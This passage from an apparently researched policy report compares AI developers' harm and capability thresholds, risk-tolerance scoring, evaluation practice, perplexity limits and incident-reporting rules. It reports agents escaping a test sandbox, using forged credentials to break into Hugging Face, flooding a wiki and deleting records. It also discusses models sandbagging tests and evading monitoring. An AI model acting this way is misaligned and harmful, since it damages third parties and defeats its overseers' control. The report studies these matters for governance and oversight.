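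If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the newer thresholds are at least 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money. The ratio of money to deaths also differs. The newer definition pairs 50 deaths with $1 billion, or $20 million per death, while the older one pairs 2,000 deaths with $200 billion, or $100 million per death. OpenAI presumably never meant either ratio as the value of a life, but anyone who ranks events by one of these definitions will apply its ratio.

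Some invented events show how the definitions differ in use.

| Event | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| One attack on hospital computers leads to 400 deaths | Below | Above |
| One attack destroys $30 billion of property | Below | Above |
| 400 unconnected attacks do $600 million of damage each, or $240 billion in total | Above, if losses are added together | Below |
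| An agent deletes a firm's records, at a cost of $2 million | Below | Below |

The third row depends on the words "single incident", which appear in the newer definition but not the older one. Because of them, the newer definition can leave out a large harm made up of many smaller ones, even though its numbers are much lower. The newer definition also refers to property damage or losses, while the older one refers to economic damage. Outages like the one at PocketOS mostly cause lost business, and it is not obvious that a billion dollars of lost trade would count as a property loss. However, OpenAI says its definition of systemic risk "includes" these cases, so it could also treat other events as serious.

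OpenAI's descriptions of dangerous abilities hardly changed when it greatly lowered its harm figure. Tier 3 for cyber offence in the newer document is almost word for word the Critical level in the older one, and Tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical weapons likewise repeat the High and Critical levels. Killing 50 people is easier than killing thousands, so one might expect a company with the lower figure to look for danger in weaker models.

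OpenAI probably did not derive its capability thresholds from either figure. If it had worked back from a risk limit, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend, a change this large would normally have moved the thresholds. OpenAI could argue that they did not need to move because a model below them adds too little to cause even the smaller harm. That is plausible for biological weapons, where a novice may fail completely without good advice, but less convincing for cyberattacks. A model in Tier 1, the lowest, may already give "material technical assistance" to attackers who use known methods, and OpenAI's examples for the tier include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. Known methods might well be enough to cause a billion dollars of damage.

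So the lower figure has most of its practical effect outside the capability thresholds. It widens the range of events OpenAI has to consider when it assesses systemic risk. The newer document also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of subjects. Loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This is one of the few places in these documents where an agent's own actions define the harm.

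The newer framework also has legal force, because the California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. SaferAI points out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of fines gives companies a reason to put their firmest promises in other documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes an instruction to halt development at the Critical level, but OpenAI did not repeat it beside the matching tiers in the document it wrote for regulators.

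### How a cyber ability stands in for harm

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds show how many steps can separate a model's abilities from deaths or financial losses. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale cyberattacks. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful software flaws.

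A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two tests. In the first, the model uses tools to find and build working "zero-day" exploits of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists. In the second, the model devises and carries out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework, but it was still using these tests in September, when it found that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restates the tests.

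For a malicious person to turn such an ability into severe harm, several things have to happen in order.

| Step | How OpenAI's framework handles it |
|---|---|
| The model can find and exploit flaws | Evaluators test it |
| Someone who wants to do serious damage gets access to the model | Assumed when setting the threshold |
| The safeguards fail to stop that person | Assessed separately, once a model has reached the threshold |
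| The attack works on a live target, despite its defenders | Partly tested, on well-defended systems |
| The break-in kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs hundreds of billions of dollars | Assumed when setting the threshold |

At the High level, the last step depends on the number of attacks. OpenAI is concerned that automation could greatly increase the number of ordinary attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. If a successful attack cost its victim $5 million on average, it would take 40,000 of them to do $200 billion of damage. The likelihood of this depends on how many criminals would use the model and how quickly defenders, who may have the same model, could repair their systems. OpenAI publishes no estimate of either quantity, though it lists helping to improve cyber defence among its responses.

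At the Critical level, a few attacks could be enough to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI writes that the ability to exploit all software could lead to catastrophe if someone used it against military or industrial systems, or against OpenAI itself. This assumes that breaking into a system can lead to harm on that scale. Breaking into a power company's computers does not necessarily cut off the power, and a power cut causes thousands of deaths only if it lasts long enough and backup supplies fail. The framework has no number for any of these steps.

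Harm could also occur without a malicious person. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber abilities that could also act for long periods without direction might get past the company's own monitoring and sandboxing (the isolation of a running model from other systems). OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. This danger depends on the model's inclinations as well as its abilities, and a more capable model is not necessarily more inclined to cause harm. After agents taking a hacking test broke into a third party's systems, OpenAI built a simulation to tempt its models into doing the same. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. A threshold based on ability alone would still rank Astra as the more dangerous of the two.

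The stand-in is still useful because OpenAI can start work on safeguards without predicting who will attack whom. A model that reaches the threshold gets a fuller assessment, in which the company considers how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place. Even reaching the Critical level does not rule out release, and Astra went on sale with stronger protections in September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold is best understood as a trigger for closer assessment, not as a measure of how much harm OpenAI will accept.

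### How the frameworks score on risk tolerance

SaferAI's December 2025 study is the most detailed attempt to find out whether companies have said how much risk they will accept. SaferAI assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process.

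Each company received one of seven possible scores, from 0 to 100 percent, on each criterion. A score of 25 percent means the company has partly addressed the criterion with limited detail, and 50 percent means it has a structured approach with important gaps. Vague promises ("we may consider") score lower than firm ones. One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

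| | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary framework that combines the best text any company has written on each criterion. It would score three times the median overall, so most companies could improve substantially by borrowing from competitors. Borrowing would help least with risk analysis, which covers risk tolerance and thresholds, because no company has a good version to copy.

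SaferAI defines a risk tolerance as the most risk a company is willing to accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining one. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could measure, and none published probability or severity scores for the risk scenarios it had identified.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm is only half of a tolerance because it gives an amount of harm but no maximum probability. A complete tolerance might be "no more than a one in 100,000 chance per year that our models contribute to an event that kills 1,000 people" (the numbers are invented). The Frontier Governance Framework, which came after the study, has the same gap. OpenAI considers both the scale and the probability of harm when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it gives no figures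 for what counts as acceptable.

These scores warrant some caution. SaferAI judged documents and did not examine what companies do, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. It checked whether a framework contained a commitment, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to ever apply. SaferAI chose the weights and took the criteria from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the study. It had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclosed the work with G42 and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scores.

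The ranking depends a lot on the method. AI Lab Watch, another assessment, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5 because it looked at more than the frameworks. Anthropic's scores in the ranking are for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. The finding on risk tolerance is more robust than the ranking, since all twelve companies scored poorly and small changes in the weights would not alter that.

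### Whether to limit abilities or risk

The main argument for capability thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the probability of catastrophic harm from AI at all well. The yearly chance that attackers use a model to cause severe harm is roughly a product of the steps in the cyber example:

P(severe harm) = P(attempt) × P(safeguards fail) × P(attack succeeds) × P(damage is severe)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a developer's best estimate is 0.1 percent a year, and that its estimate of each factor is typically wrong by a factor of three in one direction or the other. If all four errors point the same way, the true figure could be 81 times higher or lower, which means anything from about 0.001 to 8 percent. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, but the typical error would still be about ninefold. A limit of 0.5 percent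 would be little help in deciding whether to release that model.

Companies can't use experience to narrow the range of estimates much, because these harms have never occurred. A capability threshold at least lets a company act without waiting for better estimates. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out.

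Capability thresholds also involve uncertainty. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance, in great detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold or which safeguards would then be enough. A described ability is easier to test than a probability, but people can still disagree about what counts as "significantly help" or "many hardened systems."

SaferAI gives two reasons for companies to state an explicit limit on risk. The first is that a company that states no limit still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies that it accepts the remaining risk, but outsiders find that judgement hard to examine. The second is that a stated limit lets outsiders notice if the company later relaxes its standards. A fixed limit matters more because several companies measure the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. If each accepts whatever the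 others accept, standards can fall across the industry without any company appearing to lower its own.

A further reason is that the same ability carries different risks in different settings, as the PocketOS case showed. A model is less dangerous when 100 vetted security researchers can use it than when 100 million people can, yet it reaches the same capability threshold in both cases. Only an estimate of risk, however rough, can reflect this difference.

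Campos and colleagues would tie the limit to day-to-day decisions with two measurable indicators. One indicates how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a hacking test, and the other indicates how well the safeguards work. If the first reaches a set value, the second must reach a set value too, and the developer must show that the risk stays within its tolerance at those values. If the safeguards fall short, the developer must pause development or deployment. This is much like an if-then commitment, except that the company has to explain where its numbers came from.

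This arrangement partly addresses the problem of bad estimates. If a hypothetical tolerance is one in 10,000 per year and a model would carry a risk of one in 100 without safeguards, the safeguards have to prevent 99 percent of the harm. If the developer thinks its estimate could be nine times too low, it should plan for a risk of nine in 100, which requires safeguards that prevent about 99.9 percent. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the requirement stricter and is no longer a reason to go without a number.

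Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that the factor of nine is also a guess, and that nobody can verify a 99.9 percent success rate against people who keep changing their methods. By the rule of three, about 3,000 independent attacks would all have to fail to support that figure. A developer could easily run 3,000 automated attacks, but real attacks aren't independent, because attackers learn from each other and one working method can spread to all of them. Anthropic declines to guarantee its safeguards for much the same reason.

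The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is also limited because those industries improved their safety practices partly by learning from accidents, as SaferAI acknowledges. It argues that AI developers should not rely on learning this way, because some of the harms could be irreversible, and so they need to do the safety work earlier. Campos and colleagues think that much of it can be done before the final training run. This is a good argument for deciding early how much risk is too much, but deciding early does not make the risk estimates more accurate.

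Companies can also use weak evidence as an excuse to leave out a risk. The AI company Cohere excludes several risks from its framework, including AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it considers studies of their likelihood immature. OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view, that harms that have never occurred may still call for significant safeguards. OpenAI's position is easier to defend, since a lack of good studies is not evidence that a risk is small.

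The two kinds of threshold can be used together, as in the procedure that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend. SaferAI's criteria give some credit for a tolerance expressed in words, such as a scenario the company will not accept, so a developer does not have to claim more precision than it has. OpenAI has published a harm figure and a set of thresholds, but not the reasoning that connects them. It could publish that reasoning even with wide ranges for every step.

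The argument from poor estimates mostly does not apply to the everyday damage that agents do. A developer whose agents cause ten small incidents a day would have a usable estimate of the rate within a week, and could then set a limit on risk directly, as the invented database company did. None of these incidents would come near 50 deaths or $1 billion, so OpenAI and Anthropic leave them to other policies. OpenAI mentions an internal incident response plan with a procedure for rating the severity of events, but the public description of the plan does not include the levels.

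## How companies decide that a threshold has been crossed

A capability threshold describes an ability in words, so a company needs a procedure for deciding whether a model has that ability. OpenAI describes most of its procedure in the Frontier Governance Framework. The procedure starts with automated tests and ends with a judgement by a few senior people.

### From test to finding

Before deployment, OpenAI tests its models on proxy tasks, which stand in for abilities that nobody can safely test directly. For example, testers can't have a novice make a real pathogen, but they can ask the model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold.

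Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. They may give the model tools, more time or several attempts, or use a version without its trained refusals. A model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed a month later, once somebody writes better software around it. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

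OpenAI also checks the scores against slower and more expensive evidence. Experts try to misuse the model, and outside organisations run longer tests, such as uplift trials. In the Frontier Model Forum's example of an uplift trial, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

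The evidence then goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. If the leaders accept the remaining risk, OpenAI documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. That document could be very useful to someone reviewing an accident later.

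OpenAI says its finding on whether a threshold has been crossed reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were, so preset scores alone don't decide it. A company needs some discretion because a test can turn out to be faulty, but it can also use that discretion to explain away a score it dislikes.

### Why failing is stronger evidence than passing

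OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. These evaluations are proxies that usually cover only part of the dangerous task. For example, a model that can't correct a laboratory protocol probably can't coach a novice through making a weapon, but a model that can correct the protocol may still be useless at the other steps.

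In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 100 models have a dangerous ability. Of these, 95 percent pass the proxy test, as do 40 percent of the models without the ability.

| Test result | Models with the ability | Models without it | Chance that a model with this result has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 1 | 48 | 2% |
| Pass | 19 | 32 | 37% |

If the model fails the test, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20 percent to 2 percent, which may be low enough to stop worrying. A pass raises that chance only to 37 percent, so the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

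Failing the test is weaker evidence that a model is harmless when the testers elicit its abilities poorly. If only 60 percent of the dangerous models pass, the other eight fail along with the 48 harmless ones. A model that fails then has a 14 percent chance of being dangerous.

A model might also underperform on purpose. Even the lowest of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control includes models that can recognise a test when prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always rule out sabotage by its models, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. As models improve, failing a test may therefore become weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability being tested.

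### The "cannot rule out" rule

A company whose model has passed its proxy tests can wait for proof that the model is dangerous or act as though the model has crossed the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both acted without waiting for proof when the risk was biological weapons.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a set of protections that Anthropic's policy at the time tied to a model's abilities. Some of the evidence came from a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, the safety document published with it, those who used Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for those with only the internet.

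Making a working weapon is much harder than writing a good plan for one. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had for every earlier model, but it did not say that the model definitely had. It called applying ASL-3 precautionary and provisional. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day.

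According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. Its evidence included tests of biological threat planning and laboratory troubleshooting, and an outside assessment by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way in August.

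The "cannot rule out" rule lets a company act before anyone has proved a danger, which matters when discovering the danger by accident would do great harm. It also produces many false alarms. In the invented example, a company that applies safeguards to every model that passes covers 19 of the 20 dangerous ones, but 32 of the 51 models it restricts are harmless. Filters then block some legitimate questions from biologists, although Anthropic reduces this problem by exempting some trusted users.

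The public also learns less from this rule than it may seem, because a model "treated as High" may not have the ability. Once the safeguards are running, the company has less reason to pay for the trials that would show whether it does.

The consequences of treating a threshold as crossed also depend on the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI could both release their 2025 models once they had added protections. When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in August 2026, it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A company can more easily act on its doubts when the response is a filter it has already built. It is under more pressure to dismiss them when the response stops its own research, and it still decides for itself what counts as ruling a danger out.

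### When the tests run out

Once every new model passes a test, the test is no longer useful for ruling anything out, and researchers call it saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam for AI models. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Scores much above 93 percent are impossible without cheating, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

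One remedy is to combine many tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes a method that Anthropic introduced in its policy evaluations for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The method places models and tests on a single scale, using a statistical technique from educational testing. In the simplest version of that technique,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

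so a model has a 50 percent chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and about 88 percent on a task two units easier. A company can estimate a model's ability from whichever tests it has taken, even if different models took different ones. The index is good for noticing when progress speeds up. But it is an average of many skills, and somebody still has to judge which score would correspond to a dangerous one.

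Anthropic used a much less formal method in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding tools.

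The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would all have ticked that box, giving Anthropic the same result as if they had all put it at zero. METR suggested adding an option below 1 percent or letting people write in any figure.

Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, and METR, which saw summaries of the exchanges, found no reason to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic did not question the people who had given the reassuring answer, some of whom might also have misread the threshold. Checking only the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring, even if everyone involved is honest.

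Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that the company had counted the missing response as a no, and expected Anthropic to correct this.

The wording of the survey may have influenced the answers too. The introduction described the survey as one of the company's main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and a table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubts that people can answer such questions accurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Those programmers overrated the AI, so the trial doesn't suggest that Anthropic's staff underrated theirs, but it is a good reason not to base a finding on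 impressions.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use arrives only after release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model.

METR also disputed the definition. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress enormously even while people still chose the overall direction. A company that tests for the wrong ability can correctly conclude that its model lacks that ability and still miss the danger.

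### The incentive not to find out

Companies have to answer these open questions while knowing the consequences of each answer. If crossing a threshold means months of delay while competitors continue, staff have a strong reason to look for another explanation of a high score. Without lying, they can ask for one more test, decide that the elicitation was unrealistic, or read "significantly help" a little more strictly than last time.

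Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for changing its policy in 2026. The new policy also stresses a related problem, that a careful developer who pauses alone may let developers with the weakest protections set the pace. For that reason, Anthropic won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. A less demanding response should make it easier for a developer to admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission then leads to less action.

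The new policy replaces fixed safety levels with a requirement for strong arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument is, and thinks that third parties should ideally judge. It has begun to give third parties access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own work. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers now have to trust METR's judgement rather than Anthropic's.

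### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

A number that every company calculated in the same way would leave less room for judgement. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a number in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026).

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, over a passage of N tokens, then

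loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given four tokens equal probability each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Lower values are better, so a limit on AI would set a minimum that developers agree not to go below.

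Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and expects more of them as the logarithm of perplexity enters a range of about 0.68 to 0.70. If that figure is the loss per token as defined above, the perplexity is about 2. Developers would stop at an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had passed a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. This would be an if-then commitment based on a measured quantity rather than the descriptions used in existing frameworks.

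Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. The company that splits the passage into 1,200 tokens gets a loss of 0.75 per token and its model is within the limit, while the one that splits it into 1,350 gets 0.67 and its model is past it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also have to agree on a test passage and keep it out of their training data.

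Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves at tasks such as coding through reward.

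Kaplan's figures, reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), strongly support this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw the same problem in OpenAI's own graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together although they are almost three years apart.

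Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing, by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse but the finished model is just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

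In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied downloadable reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If leading companies' private models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would hold under a real cap, since companies would put all their effort into the other methods.

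Perplexity is also a less direct measure of harm than the thresholds it would supplement. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A limit of 0.69 therefore has no known relation to deaths or financial losses. It could still work as an early filter, like the EU's threshold for computing power.

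Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that companies worry about, but assessing them requires much of the judgement that a single number was supposed to remove. METR had assessed the speed-up of research at Anthropic a month earlier, when the company withheld most of the best evidence. Pachocki had faced the same worry about helping competitors, but published OpenAI's figures anyway.

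## How incidents caused by AI agents are classed

Capability thresholds apply before anything has gone wrong, while other definitions determine whether damage done by an agent counts as an incident, how serious it is, and whom the developer has to tell. An intrusion in July 2026 is a good test of these definitions because it injured nobody but alarmed almost everyone who studied it.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

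OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on an unreleased research model, and to a lesser extent on GPT-5.6 Sol, got out of that environment. Nobody had told them to attack another company, but they then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, apparently because they expected to find answers to the test there.

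OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

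Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found that the agents could have changed its private source code, but saw no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

### The OECD's levels

In 2024 the OECD published a set of definitions that governments could share. An AI hazard is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm. An AI incident is one in which it directly or indirectly does lead to harm, of at least one of these kinds:

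- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A serious incident involves a death or a serious version of one of these harms. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible to qualify. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

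The Hugging Face intrusion was almost certainly an incident under the OECD's definition. The definition includes harm from developing an AI system, so it applies even though the models were only being tested. Copying a company's private code without permission is also a fairly clear harm to its property. It is harder to decide whether the incident was serious, because the OECD sets no threshold in people, dollars or records for serious harm to property. Hugging Face's quick recovery suggests that the incident wasn't serious.

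The OECD also defines a serious hazard as an event that could plausibly have led to a serious incident or a disaster. The intrusion fits this category well because many developers download models from Hugging Face, and an intruder who could change its code might have been able to harm many of them. The OECD's terms therefore allow the intrusion to be rated both as an ordinary incident, for the damage it did, and as a serious hazard, for the damage it could have done. A company that publishes only one of these ratings can choose the more convenient one.

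### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act has no separate category for hazards.

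Only the last two results could apply to Hugging Face. If the copied data included personal information, exposing it might have infringed someone's right to data protection. Otherwise, the classification again depends on what "serious" means.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines in days and adds a category for cybersecurity breaches. California and New York set their own deadlines for reporting "critical safety incidents".

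| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |
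| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the Code, a developer has twice as long to report a death as to report a cybersecurity breach, so these deadlines don't rank incidents by severity. Breaches presumably have the shorter deadline because they may still be spreading and other companies need to protect themselves.

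The intrusion fits the Code's five-day category better than any other legal definition. The AI Act regulates models on the European market, which complicates this classification because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and agents running on it repeated part of the attack and copied some private data into a public dataset.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the Code's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the event, and that reports go to regulators, not to the public. OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, so its five-day deadline was 25 July. If the five days had run from the start of the intrusion, the deadline would have been 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything. A company can't reasonably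 be expected to report what it doesn't know, but the rule also gives developers with poor monitoring more time and never requires them to report incidents they don't detect.

### The California and New York rules

California's Senate Bill 53 covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
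- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk using the same figures as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident, but the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An event that killed 30 people and seriously injured 40 would therefore exceed the law's 50-person threshold but not OpenAI's.

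The first test doesn't apply to the intrusion because nobody was injured. The second includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This describes the intrusion well, but the damage was far below the required amount. The third doesn't apply because the loss of control caused no injury.

The remaining category is deception. The agents used forged credentials to get past OpenAI's own controls, which is deceptive in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could argue that they tricked software and not the company. It could also argue that the intrusion began in a test, but that exception probably doesn't apply because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The hardest question is whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's own statement that highly capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that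 no human directed" suggests that it did, but the models were running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

New York's RAISE Act uses a matching definition with a shorter deadline, but it was not yet in force in July 2026.

The same definitions give different results for two less dramatic events: the PocketOS deletion and a case in which OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki with posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

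| Definition | Hugging Face intrusion | Wiki posts | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| OECD serious incident | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| AI Act serious incident | Unclear | No | Probably not |
| Code of Practice serious cybersecurity breach | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| California critical safety incident | Only through the deception test | Very unlikely | No |

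California's definition has the widest gap. Apart from the deception test, it requires an injury or enormous damage, so a developer can lose control of its agents for days without having to report it as a critical safety incident. Lawmakers had a reason to set a high threshold, since a rule covering every misbehaving agent would overwhelm a small state office with reports. But a near miss may be the only warning before an incident that injures people.

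On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion under laws that don't require a minimum number of deaths. The claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### Severity levels inside companies

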